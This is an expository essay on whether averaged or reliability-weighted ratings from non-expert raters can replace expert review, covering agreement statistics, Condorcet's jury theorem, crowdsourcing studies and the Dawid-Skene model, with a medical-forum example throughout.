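# Non-expert raters as judges of quality, and how far weighted crowd ratings can replace expert review

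## Raters, quality and the expert standard

Non-expert rating is the practice of asking people without professional training in a field to judge work in that field. Organisations use it when they have more work to judge than experts can read. Suppose a medical question-and-answer forum receives 5,000 answers a month, and the three doctors who advise it have time to read 300. Each answer is an item, the thing being rated. The forum's ordinary members are lay raters because they rate items without medical training. The doctors' verdicts form the expert standard. The forum can compare the members' ratings with that standard on the 300 answers both groups have read. It then has to use that comparison to decide how far to trust the members on the other 4,700.

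Google has faced the same shortage of experts in checking advertisements against its policies. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a post on Unofficial Google Data Science, a blog by the company's data scientists, describes one expert group too small for the volume of ads and larger groups of generalists whose labels should be as close to expert quality as possible. Researchers face the shortage on a smaller scale. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares labels from experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model. The experts' labels were the best, but the experts had time for only part of the work.

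People who need to judge quality can average the lay ratings, weight the raters, keep the experts, or use lay ratings to predict a few expert verdicts. The choice depends on what "quality" means for the items being rated and what standard a rating must meet to replace an expert verdict.

### Facts, trained judgments and tastes

An answer on the forum might state the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The official leaflet settles whether that dose is correct, even if a doctor remembers a different one.

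Deciding whether the advice suits a patient with these symptoms takes trained judgment. There may well be a right answer. Olivier Sibony, who wrote *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman and Cass Sunstein, points out in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that when two doctors give different diagnoses, at least one must be wrong. But nobody can look the answer up, and the usual way to find it is to ask people with the training. Those people disagree among themselves, often by more than they expect. Sibony said on the podcast Social Science Bites (2021) that insurance adjusters guessed their estimates would differ by around 10 percent, but the real differences ran as high as 55 percent.

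Whether readers find the answer clear and kind depends on what they like, so the members' ratings are themselves the standard, as long as the raters resemble the readers. A doctor's opinion would only be a guess at what those readers think.

Whether lay raters can replace experts is a different question for each kind of quality. A lay rater checking a fact with the relevant leaflet open may be more accurate than an expert without it. There are no experts to replace on matters of taste. The hard cases are judgments that require training, where the expert standard is the closest available approximation to the right answer. A rating form that contains only the question "How good is this answer?" mixes all of these, and two raters can give different scores because they interpreted the question differently.

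Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that collecting labels is a form of measurement. It requires defining the concept, building an instrument (here, the question and its instructions), applying it, and checking the results. They reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers on annotation teams, and concluded that teams commonly skip the earlier steps and check only whether the raters agree. Raters who all misread the instructions in the same way would still pass this check.

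### Consistency and validity

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy has high consistency, which psychometrics calls reliability, because repeated measurements of the same thing agree. It falls short on validity, the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Averaging ten readings would not remove the two-kilogram error. In an interview with Thought Economics, Sunstein uses a similar scale to explain the difference between bias, an error that always points the same way, and noise, the scatter of readings that ought to be identical.

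Anyone who knows that a scale reads two kilograms too high can subtract them. Unofficial Google Data Science illustrates a worse failure of validity with the example of using a scale to measure height. Heavier people tend to be taller, so the readings would be somewhat correlated with height, but repeating or correcting them would not turn them into measurements of height. Lay ratings can fail in either way. Members of a forum might score every medical answer a point too generously, or they might score friendliness when the ratings are meant to measure medical soundness.

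Google's trial of new labelling tools shows that consistency and validity can move in opposite directions, so judging tools by consistency alone can favour the worse ones. The generalists who kept the old tools agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they flagged too many ads as violations. Those with the new tools agreed with one another less, yet their combined labels came much closer to the experts' labels.

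### Correlation and kappa

The usual measure of agreement between scores on a scale is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Rank correlation measures agreement in the order of the scores and ignores the distances between them.

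For yes/no labels and other categories, the obvious measure is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. That share can mislead badly. Imagine two people who label photographs by rolling a die, each answering "yes" on a six and "no" otherwise. They will agree 72% of the time without looking at a single photograph. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now called Cohen's kappa:

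κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is about 0 for the dice-rollers and 1 for perfect agreement.

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label dominates. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) covers 1,600 machine-written summaries whose fluency three experts had scored from 1 to 5. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of them. An AI judge (a language model that rates items in place of a person) could therefore match the experts 86% of the time by answering 5 to everything, and its kappa would be 0. The two AI judges in the study matched the experts on far fewer summaries, 13% and 25%, mostly because they scored lower. Yet their scores tended to rise with the experts' scores, with rank correlations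 of 0.25 and 0.30.

Kappa tends to fall when nearly all items belong to one category, even if the raters are just as good, so kappas from different collections of items are hard to compare.

### How much averaging helps

A single lay rating is usually noisy, and the standard remedy is to collect several and average them. How much this helps follows from a short argument. Treat each rating as a true score plus a random error, where "true score" means the average that an endless supply of similar raters would give the item. Consistency is then the share of the variation in ratings that comes from true scores. Call it R for a single rating and fix the total variance at 1, so that true scores contribute R and errors 1 − R. Now add up k ratings of each item. The true score enters k times over, which multiplies its variance by k². The errors are unrelated and partly cancel, so their combined variance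 grows only k-fold. The new share is k²R / (k²R + k(1 − R)), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula, published independently by Charles Spearman and William Brown in 1910:

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If single-rater consistency is 0.2, which is poor, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of 10 ratings a reliability of 2 / 2.8, or 0.71. With 25 raters, the reliability is 5 / 5.8, or 0.86. Values as low as 0.2 occur even among experts. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the scores of 16 expert raters correlated with one another at only 0.158 on average.

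The formula also agrees with data. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) collected 13 ratings of similarity in meaning for each of 353 word pairs, then repeated the process. The consistency between the two rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, where the formula predicts 0.95.

All of this assumes that raters' errors are unrelated. If many raters make the same mistake for the same reason, the mistake becomes part of the "true score", and adding more raters reproduces it more exactly.

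### The ceiling on correlation with experts

The expert standard is also an average of a few noisy judgments, and that noise limits how closely anything else can match it. Bland and Altman (1986) pointed out in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* that if an old medical instrument gives variable readings, even a perfect new one will not agree with it.

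*RHO-PERFECT* (Cumlin, 2026) derives the size of the limit for rating data. A perfect predictor would give each item the average verdict of an endless supply of experts. The expert standard equals this prediction plus the leftover error of the few experts who took part. Because that error is unrelated to the prediction, the covariance of the prediction and the standard (how far they vary together) is just the variance of the prediction. Dividing this by both standard deviations gives their correlation, which is the square root of the prediction's variance over the standard's variance. This ratio of variances is the standard's consistency, R_k, so no correlation with the standard can exceed √R_k.

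| Raters behind the standard (single-rater consistency 0.2) | Consistency of their average | Highest possible correlation with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Cumlin tested the relation by splitting existing collections of ratings in half. In one collection of speech clips, the two halves correlated at about 0.28, so even a perfect predictor could not be expected to correlate with either half above 0.53. A raw correlation of 0.5 would be close to the best possible for that collection but mediocre for one with more consistent ratings. Noise in the lay ratings lowers the correlation further. If a lay average and an expert average each have a consistency of 0.71, their expected correlation is also 0.71, even if the two groups would agree perfectly given enough ratings.

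Crowd ratings can be highly consistent and still barely correlate with expert ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed SummEval, a public set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had scored on four qualities, including coherence and fluency. One crowdworker's scores had a consistency of about 0.49 and the average of five about 0.83, which puts the ceiling on the average's correlation with other scores near 0.91. The crowd's averages correlated with the experts' averages at only 0.01 to 0.07. The crowd's scores were not random, since they varied with the news article being summarised, but they hardly varied with which of 16 systems had written the summary. The choice of system accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' scores. Training may not explain the whole gap, because the experts had also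 revised their scores after seeing one another's and the crowdworkers had not. The figures do not show which panel was right, but they do show that this crowd could not replace these experts, which checking the crowd's consistency would not have revealed.

### Three senses of standing in for an expert

If the forum wants members' ratings to replace the doctors' for sorting better answers higher, the members' scores need to rise and fall with the doctors' across answers, and correlation is the right test. If it wants to know which contributors write the best answers, as an AI developer wants to know which of two systems is better, the members and doctors only need to rank the contributors in the same order. If it has to decide which answers to take down, the members need to reach the same decision as the doctors on each answer.

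Raters can disagree about many individual items and still rank the sources of those items in nearly the same order. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges re-judge 4,000 contests between pairs of chatbot answers, each already decided by one user's vote. Two of the judges agreed only weakly with the votes, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30, partly because single votes are themselves noisy. Yet they ranked the nine competing systems almost exactly as the voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Errors that favour no system cancel over hundreds of contests, but those that favour some systems do not, and another judge, with a kappa of 0.05, had a rank correlation of only 0.22. The votes recorded lay preferences, so the study shows how errors affect rankings but has no bearing on expertise.

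Ratings can also correlate highly across items and still lead to wrong decisions on many of them. In the simplest case, members score every answer exactly one point above the doctors. The correlation is then 1, but a rule that keeps answers members score 4 or more will keep every answer the doctors gave a 3. The forum can fix this by raising the cutoff by one point.

Scatter can't be corrected in this way. Bland and Altman used a large and a small meter to measure how fast 17 people could breathe out. The two sets of readings correlated at 0.94, but for any one person the small meter might read 80 litres a minute below the large one or 76 above it, which they judged unacceptable for clinical use. The correlation was high largely because people's readings ranged from under 200 litres a minute to over 600, so an error of 80 was small by comparison. They advised deciding in advance how large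 a difference would be harmless, then checking whether the differences stay within that limit.

The same arithmetic applies to ratings. Suppose lay and expert scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9, a higher correlation than most studies of lay raters are likely to find. With a cutoff in the middle, about one item in seven will fall above it on one score and below it on the other. If the forum features only the tenth of answers that members rate highest, it will leave out roughly three in ten of the answers the doctors would have picked.

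*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with three independent human reviewers on 45 solutions to German law exam problems. The judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at 0.76, and overall it was neither harsher nor more lenient than they were. On individual solutions, its score typically differed from their average by 2.7 grade points, on a scale of 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass, and kappa for the pass/fail decision was 0.60. To test whether the judge could replace a reviewer, Nagl and colleagues compared it with each of the five people in the reviewing pool at predicting the grade given by the problem's author. It matched or beat three of the five on solutions written by people, but none on solutions written by AI systems.

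## The view that enough lay ratings, averaged, match an expert

A plain average counts every rater equally. On the forum, it would be the mean of the members' scores for an answer, or their majority verdict on a yes-or-no question. This way of using lay ratings takes the least work, because nobody has to find out which members are good judges. If the members' errors mostly cancel, a large enough group should be about as accurate as a doctor.

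### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, gave this argument an exact form in 1785. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, that a group settles by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its two premises. The voters' errors are independent, so whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. And every voter has the same probability p of being right, which is greater than one half. If both premises hold, the probability of a correct majority rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. (The theorem compares groups of odd size, which cannot tie.)

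Under these premises, the share of correct votes settles close to p as the number of raters grows, and since p is above one half, the majority is almost certainly correct in a large group. If three raters are each right 60% of the time, all three will be right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. Their majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 such raters, the figure is about 75%.

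Adding two raters to a group can change its majority verdict only when that verdict depends on a single deciding vote. If each rater is right with probability p, the chance that the deciding vote is wrong and both new raters are right is (1 − p)p², and the chance that it is right and both new raters are wrong is p(1 − p)². At p = 0.6 these chances are 0.144 and 0.096, so the new raters correct a wrong verdict more often than they overturn a right one. At p = 0.45 they are 0.111 and 0.136, so the new raters make the group less accurate.

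| Number of raters | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 42.5% | 64.8% | 89.6% |
| 11 | 37% | 75% | 99% |
| 25 | 31% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 16% | 98% | over 99.9% |

By these figures, the number of lay raters needed to match an expert depends on how accurate each rater is. If a doctor is right about 90% of the time, a majority vote of three raters who are each right 80% of the time does nearly as well, but it takes about 40 raters who are each right 60% of the time. Raters who are right 45% of the time can't match the doctor in any number, because adding more makes the majority less accurate. The same raters can be right more than half the time on some questions and less than half on others. They may be good at spotting that an answer ignores half of what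 the patient asked, but worse than chance on a popular misconception, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, larger groups tend to judge better, but even huge groups can be wrong because people who share misleading evidence make the same mistakes.

For scores on a scale, averaging comes with a guarantee that needs neither of Condorcet's premises. Let t be an item's true quality, x the individual scores and m their mean. Then

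(m − t)² = average of (x − t)² − average of (x − m)²

If the true quality is 4 and four raters give 2, 3, 4 and 5, their squared errors average 1.5, and the spread (variance) of their scores around the mean of 3.5 is 1.25. The mean's own squared error is the difference, 0.25. The same subtraction works for any set of ratings, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the raters' average squared error. For a given level of individual error, the mean is more accurate when the raters disagree more. Averaging is therefore safer than picking one rater at random. Whether the average matches an expert depends on how much of the raters' error is spread, which only a comparison with experts can settle.

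### Five language tasks, ten raters per item

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people small sums for short tasks, made such comparisons cheap. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) used the site to collect ten lay labels per item on five language tasks that already had reference labels.

In the largest comparison with individual experts, lay raters scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and from −100 to 100 for how negative or positive they were overall. Six experts had already done the same. Snow and colleagues measured how well each expert's scores correlated with the average of the other five, then ran the same test on the averaged scores of different numbers of lay raters. Across the seven scales, the average correlation was 0.60 for one expert, 0.43 for one lay rater, 0.61 for four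 lay raters together and 0.69 for ten. The number of lay raters needed to match one expert ranged from two for anger, disgust and sadness to seven for joy and nine for surprise.

Fear was the exception. The experts agreed closely on it, at 0.71, while one lay rater reached 0.42 and even ten together reached only 0.69. This may just have been too few raters. If their errors are unrelated, the correlation of a k-person average with the experts is

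r_k = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)R))

where r₁ is one lay rater's correlation with the experts and R is again single-rater consistency. Fitting the formula to the results for one and ten raters gives an R of about 0.30 for fear, and the curve then passes the single expert at about 15 raters. That is an extrapolation, but the same fit reproduces the published results for two raters on anger and nine on surprise.

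The finding that four non-experts equal one expert compares an average of several lay ratings with a single expert's rating. An average of several experts would also have beaten one expert, so the finding is narrower than it sounds. It shows the price of replacing one more expert opinion, which was tiny at the rates of the time, when all 7,000 emotion labels cost two dollars.

The other four tasks had simpler answers.

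| Task | Items | Result with ten lay raters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score how similar two words are in meaning | 30 word pairs | Correlation of 0.952 with scores from a 1991 study | 0.958 in an earlier repeat of that study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 sentence pairs | 89.7% match with the reference labels | Experts agreed with one another on 91% and 96% of different subsets |
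| Decide which of two events came first | 462 pairs of verbs | 94% match | No expert figure for this version |
| Choose one of three meanings of "president" | 177 passages | 99.4% match | 98% for the best software |

In the "president" task, the lay majority differed from the reference label on only one of 177 passages, which began with the Egyptian president saying that he would visit Libya. The reference label classed him as the head of a company. Nine of the ten lay raters chose a different meaning, and Snow and colleagues checked the passage and found that the raters were right, which made the lay majority correct on all 177. An expert can make a slip when labeling, and ten people reading the same sentence are unlikely to make the same slip independently.

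Snow and colleagues also used the labels to train a simple program to predict the emotional scores of new headlines. On five of the seven scales, it did better when trained on one lay label per headline than on one expert's labels. They suggested that this was because lay labels mix several people's habits, while a single expert's habits affect the whole training set. The predictions were weak either way, with average correlations of 0.14 for lay labels and 0.12 for expert labels.

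Part of this success came from the choice of tasks. Snow and colleagues picked ones that seemed natural and easy for untrained people to learn, and they simplified one of them. The original event task had 14 possible relations between events, and experts agreed at a rate of only 0.77. The lay raters chose only between "before" and "after". All the tasks used multiple-choice answers or numbers within a fixed range. (Correcting for individual raters' biases, a step beyond plain averaging, raised accuracy further on two tasks.) The study is therefore good evidence that averaging works once someone has found a simple question to ask, but it is less informative about how often a judgment of quality can be reduced to such a question.

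### Wikipedia articles and theatre projects

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, also used Mechanical Turk, but to collect ratings of quality. Lay raters scored 14 Wikipedia articles, on subjects including Germany and Hinduism, on a seven-point scale. The study compared their scores with those of Wikipedia administrators, experienced editors who had rated the same versions in an earlier experiment.

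In the first attempt, raters earned five cents an article for scoring how well written, accurate, neutral and well structured it was, then writing what they would improve. With 15 ratings per article, the correlation with the administrators' ratings was 0.50, which was not statistically significant. Nearly half the comments were useless ("None", or the same sentence pasted under every article), and 30% of the ratings took less than a minute. Eight of the 58 raters produced 73% of the suspect work.

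In their second attempt, Kittur and colleagues had new raters answer four questions with checkable answers before scoring an article's overall quality. The raters had to count the article's references, images and sections, and supply four to six keywords that summarised it. Useless comments fell from 48.6% to 2.5%, the median time rose from a minute and a half to just over four minutes, and the correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66.

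The checkable questions made cheating about as much work as honest effort, and they directed raters to features that the administrators themselves looked at, such as references and structure. Either effect could have helped, and the experiment can't separate them. It also doesn't firmly establish that the correlation improved, because with only 14 articles, the 95% confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9. The evidence that junk responses fell is much stronger.

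Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.66 is modest for decisions about single articles. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is in the middle, the raters and the administrators would disagree about which side of the cutoff an article falls on for about 27% of articles, compared with 33% at a correlation of 0.50. The administrators' expertise was also in what Wikipedia expects of an article, and many of those expectations concern things a careful reader can see. A theologian judging the accuracy of the article on Hinduism would have set a harder standard.

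Mollick and Nanda (2015), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, had a panel of national experts assess theatre proposals from the largest crowdfunding site, then compared the experts' choices with the public's. The two agreed to a significant degree, even in a field where one might expect them to differ. When they disagreed, the public had usually funded a project that the experts would have turned down, and those projects turned out no worse than the ones both groups favoured.

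This evidence supports lay judgment, but it supports averaging only indirectly. Crowdfunding adds up pledges from people who like a proposal, while those who dislike it leave without affecting the total, so a project can succeed with the support of a small, keen minority. Backers also put in their own money, which gives them a reason to read carefully that a rater paid five cents lacks. Theatre is also partly a matter of taste, so the people who would buy tickets have a fair claim to set the standard.

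### Hostile comments and other recent tests

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares a lay majority with an expert at identifying hostility towards immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of German political parties. The distinction between attacking immigrants and criticising immigration policy is simple but hard to apply. In a first trial, ten paid raters judged only whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.175).

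Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two. Raters first judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if it did, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. The team recruited eight new raters and dropped two, one who failed attention checks and another whose answers to the second question hardly agreed with anyone else's. The remaining six had an average pairwise kappa of 0.47. Some of the improvement probably came from the screening rather than the new wording.

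An independent expert tested the majority labels by labelling 120 of the comments without seeing the raters' answers. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), whereas labelling every comment "not hostile" would have matched the expert on 70%. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the raters were unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where they split. The expert agreed with individual raters more than the raters agreed with one another (average kappa 0.65 against 0.47), as one would expect if the raters' errors were scattered around a judgment that the expert shared.

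The test is small, with a single expert and a plausible range of roughly 81% to 93% for overall agreement. It does support averaging on a contested question, and labeling 5,000 comments cost $416. But this was not quite a simple average, because dropping two of eight raters gives them a weight of zero, and someone had to decide that the outlying rater was the one in error.

Two other recent results support the same conclusion, with reservations. *Why They Link* (2026) asked paid raters why people had put links in their tweets. On 775 tweets, the raters' labels matched those of the researchers, who served as the experts, with a kappa of 0.793. But the raters had reached a high consensus on these tweets, and across the wider set they agreed only fairly well. Seeing more context helped with some of the difficult replies, and raters then reached a majority on about four in five.

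*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) covers the quality of charts and dashboards. On a scale from 1 to 5, individual lay scores differed from the experts' scores by 0.54 to 0.59 points on average, and from the lay raters' own average by 0.64 to 0.70 points. This is odd, because the average of a set of scores is usually about as close to them as any number can be. The experts' scores must have been consistently very near the middle of the lay scores. This agreement would be impressive if the experts scored the charts blind, but much less so if they had seen the lay scores first.

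### What the successful tasks share

Most of these tasks use items that take seconds to read, such as a headline, a pair of words or a TikTok comment, so even a badly paid rater is likely to read the whole item. The tasks also call for knowledge that nearly every adult has, such as what "president" means or whether a sentence about immigrants is an insult, and the evidence raters need is on the page. Wikipedia articles are long, and raters judged them better once the form directed them to things they could see and count.

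*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* shows how much the form of the answer matters. Paid raters did two tasks on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, with three raters per sentence and a majority vote in each task. In the easier task, raters chose a topic such as food or service and marked the opinion as positive, negative or neutral. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being reviewed.

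The researchers trained several language models on each set of labels, then scored the models against labels from two experienced annotators. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false labels.

| Model | Easier task: lay labels | Easier task: expert labels | Harder task: lay labels | Harder task: expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, shown 50 examples | 86.0 | 86.3 | 58.6 | 63.4 |
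| LLaMA, trained on the labels | 85.6 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 71.5 |

With lay labels, the models' F1 scores were less than a point lower on the easier task and five or six points lower on the harder one. Two older types of model scored 9 and 13 points lower on the harder task. The lay raters' F1 agreement with each other fell from 79 on the easier task to 32 on the harder one. They knew what the reviewers were praising, but they marked stretches of text that were too long or split a phrase into single words. Some of the gap may reflect familiarity with the annotation rules, since the expert labels came from a researcher who had worked on the original dataset.

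The harder task also differs from Condorcet's setting, where there are only two possible answers, so every vote is either right or wrong and one answer always wins. When raters can mark any stretch of text, three people who all noticed the same complaint may mark it in three different ways, and the majority vote then discards it. Consistent with this, the lay dataset for the harder task contained noticeably fewer labels than the expert one. Rules that count partial overlap might recover some of the lost labels, so the failure is due partly to the voting rule and partly to the raters.

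Short items and familiar words don't ensure that lay raters will match experts. The news summaries that Narayanan reanalysed were short and in everyday language, yet the lay raters agreed with one another but hardly at all with the experts. Rating a summary well requires checking it against the full article, because readers can't tell from a fluent summary alone whether it is faithful.

Members of a medical forum can judge much of what makes an answer good, including whether it addresses the question, gives a source and is clear enough for a frightened patient to follow. On those points, a dozen equally weighted votes may well match a doctor's judgment. But members can't tell when an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, and they may even prefer a confident, readable answer that leaves out the warning to a clumsy one that includes it. If so, they would choose correctly less than half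 the time on such pairs, and adding voters would make the dangerous answer more likely to win.

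## The view that raters should be weighted by inferred reliability

Some members of the forum judge medical answers better than others. A woman who has taken heart medication for twenty years may notice that an answer omits a dangerous drug interaction, while two other members approve the answer because it reads well. A plain majority vote would overrule her. Under reliability weighting, her vote counts for more if her labels on other answers suggest she is accurate. The forum needs a way to estimate each member's accuracy and a formula that turns that estimate into a weight.

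### From accuracy to weight

Suppose three forum members label answers as safe or unsafe. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Half the answers are safe, and the three make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324), if Ana and exactly one of the others are right (0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432), or if Ben and Carl are right and Ana is wrong (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036). The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, so the forum would do better to ask Ana alone.

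Bayes' theorem gives the best weights. A rater with accuracy p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to say "safe" about a safe answer as about an unsafe one, so a "safe" vote multiplies the odds that the answer is safe by p/(1 − p). An "unsafe" vote divides the odds by the same factor. Because the errors are independent, the factors from different raters multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each vote then adds or subtracts

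w = ln(p / (1 − p))

and the side with the larger total wins. Ana's weight is ln 9, or 2.20. Ben and Carl have weights of ln 1.5, or 0.41 each, and together they cannot outvote her. The weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time. If Ana says "unsafe" and both men say "safe", the odds that the answer is safe are 1.5 × 1.5 / 9, or 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. It would take six raters of Ben's accuracy, all in agreement, to overrule her.

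Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these assumptions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof, which shows that when raters split, the weighted vote always picks the side more likely to be right. They regard the assumption that half the items are safe as harmless, because anyone can estimate the true share and add it to the sum as one more term. The independence assumption does restrict the result.

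Weighting doesn't change the result when the raters are similar enough in reliability. If Ben and Carl were each right 80% of the time, their combined weight would be 2.77, which exceeds Ana's, so any two of the three would outvote the third. A plain majority would then be the best possible rule, and would be right 92.8% of the time. If Ben and Carl were each right less than 75% of the time, the best rule would be to follow Ana and ignore them.

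Equally accurate raters never need different weights, but a majority can still be the wrong threshold. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, proved that if such raters err equally often on both labels, the majority verdict is optimal exactly when the rarer label's share of the items exceeds the raters' error rate. Suppose that 5% of the forum's answers are unsafe and that members mislabel 20% of answers. When two of three members flag an answer, the chance that it is unsafe is only 17%, because most answers are safe and the wrongly flagged ones outnumber the unsafe answers correctly flagged. When all three flag it, the chance is 77%. The forum should act only on unanimous flags, and that change would help it more than refining the weights in any way.

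### Inferring accuracy without an answer key

If forum members make errors independently, how often they agree with one another is enough to work out how accurate they are.

Record "safe" as +1 and "unsafe" as −1, and multiply two raters' labels on the same answer. The product is +1 if they agree and −1 if they disagree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the average product over many answers approaches

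p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) − p₁(1 − p₂) − (1 − p₁)p₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

*Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings* (Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) infers raters' reliability without using the true labels. It measures reliability as 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a rater answers correctly. The measure is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong.

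Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of answers and with Carl on 58%, while Ben and Carl agree on 52%. With labels coded as +1 and −1, the average products of their labels are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If a, b and c are the three raters' values of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that a rater is right, then ab = 0.16, ac = 0.16 and bc = 0.04. So a² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 and a = 0.8, which means Ana is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.16 by 0.8 gives 0.2 for both Ben and Carl, so they are each right 60% of the time. This method needs at least three raters, because two raters give only one agreement rate, which is not enough to determine two accuracies. For large groups, Dalvi and colleagues put all the pairwise agreement rates in a table and use its leading eigenvector to find the accuracies that best fit them together.

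When some raters are weak, the method needs many answers labelled by the same raters. If Ben and Carl happened to agree on 53% of answers instead of 52%, the estimate of Ana's accuracy would drop from 90% to 83%. If they agreed on 51%, the estimate would exceed 100%. Even when both men have labelled the same 2,500 answers, chance typically moves their agreement rate by about one percentage point.

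The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, which gives a second solution. In it, Ana is right 10% of the time, Ben and Carl 40%, and every answer has the opposite label. Both solutions predict the same pattern of votes, so more data cannot distinguish them, and one has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) builds this assumption into its model by requiring each rater to be more likely to say "yes" when the truth is yes than when it is no. The assumption is reasonable for most tasks, but where most raters share a misconception, the calculation gives more weight to those who hold it.

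### The Dawid-Skene model

A single accuracy figure is too crude for raters who make one kind of mistake more than another, and many tasks have more than two labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents the model that most later work starts from. Dawid and Skene were concerned with errors in patient records, where nobody has the patient's true answers to check against. In their example, five anaesthetists used a standard form to grade the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them graded every form three times, several weeks apart.

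The model assumes that each item i belongs to one true, unobserved class, and that a share π(k) of all items belongs to class k. Each rater j has an error matrix whose entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that the rater gives the label l to an item whose true class is k. A perfect rater would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The model also assumes that the raters' labels are independent once the true class is fixed.

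The matrix captures a rater's caution as well as her skill. A nervous rater might flag 95% of unsafe answers but also 40% of safe ones. When she says "unsafe", she multiplies the odds that the answer is unsafe by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4. When she says "safe", she multiplies the odds that it is safe by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. Her "safe" ratings are therefore much stronger evidence than her "unsafe" ratings, but a weight based only on her overall accuracy would treat them as equal.

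Counting would fill in the matrices if the true classes were known, and Bayes' theorem would give each item's probable class if the matrices were known. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between these two calculations. The guess can be the majority verdicts or, as in *SkillAggregation* (2024), random accuracies between 0.5 and 1. Starting with accuracies above 0.5 steers the algorithm towards the solution in which raters are better than chance.

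In the expectation step, the current matrices give the probability that each item belongs to each class. Writing yᵢⱼ for the label that rater j gave to item i,

qᵢ(k) = π(k) × Πⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / Σₘ [π(m) × Πⱼ θⱼ(m, yᵢⱼ)]

Here Πⱼ multiplies over the raters who labelled the item, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the maximisation step, those probabilities serve as fractional counts for new matrices. Over the items that rater j labelled,

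θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of qᵢ(k) over items that j labelled l) / (sum of qᵢ(k) over all items that j labelled)

and π(k) becomes the average of qᵢ(k) over all items.

Ana called one answer unsafe, while Ben and Carl called it safe. If the current estimates of their accuracy are 90%, 60% and 60%, the expectation step gives the answer a 20% chance of being safe. The maximisation step then counts it as one fifth of a safe answer and four fifths of an unsafe one, so Ana gets credit for four fifths of a correct label, and Ben and Carl get credit for one fifth each. The new matrices change the probabilities for every other answer the three have labelled, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stabilise.

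Each round improves the fit to the labels or leaves it unchanged, which is why Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". The method can still stop at a solution that is better only than similar ones, so a different starting point may give a different result.

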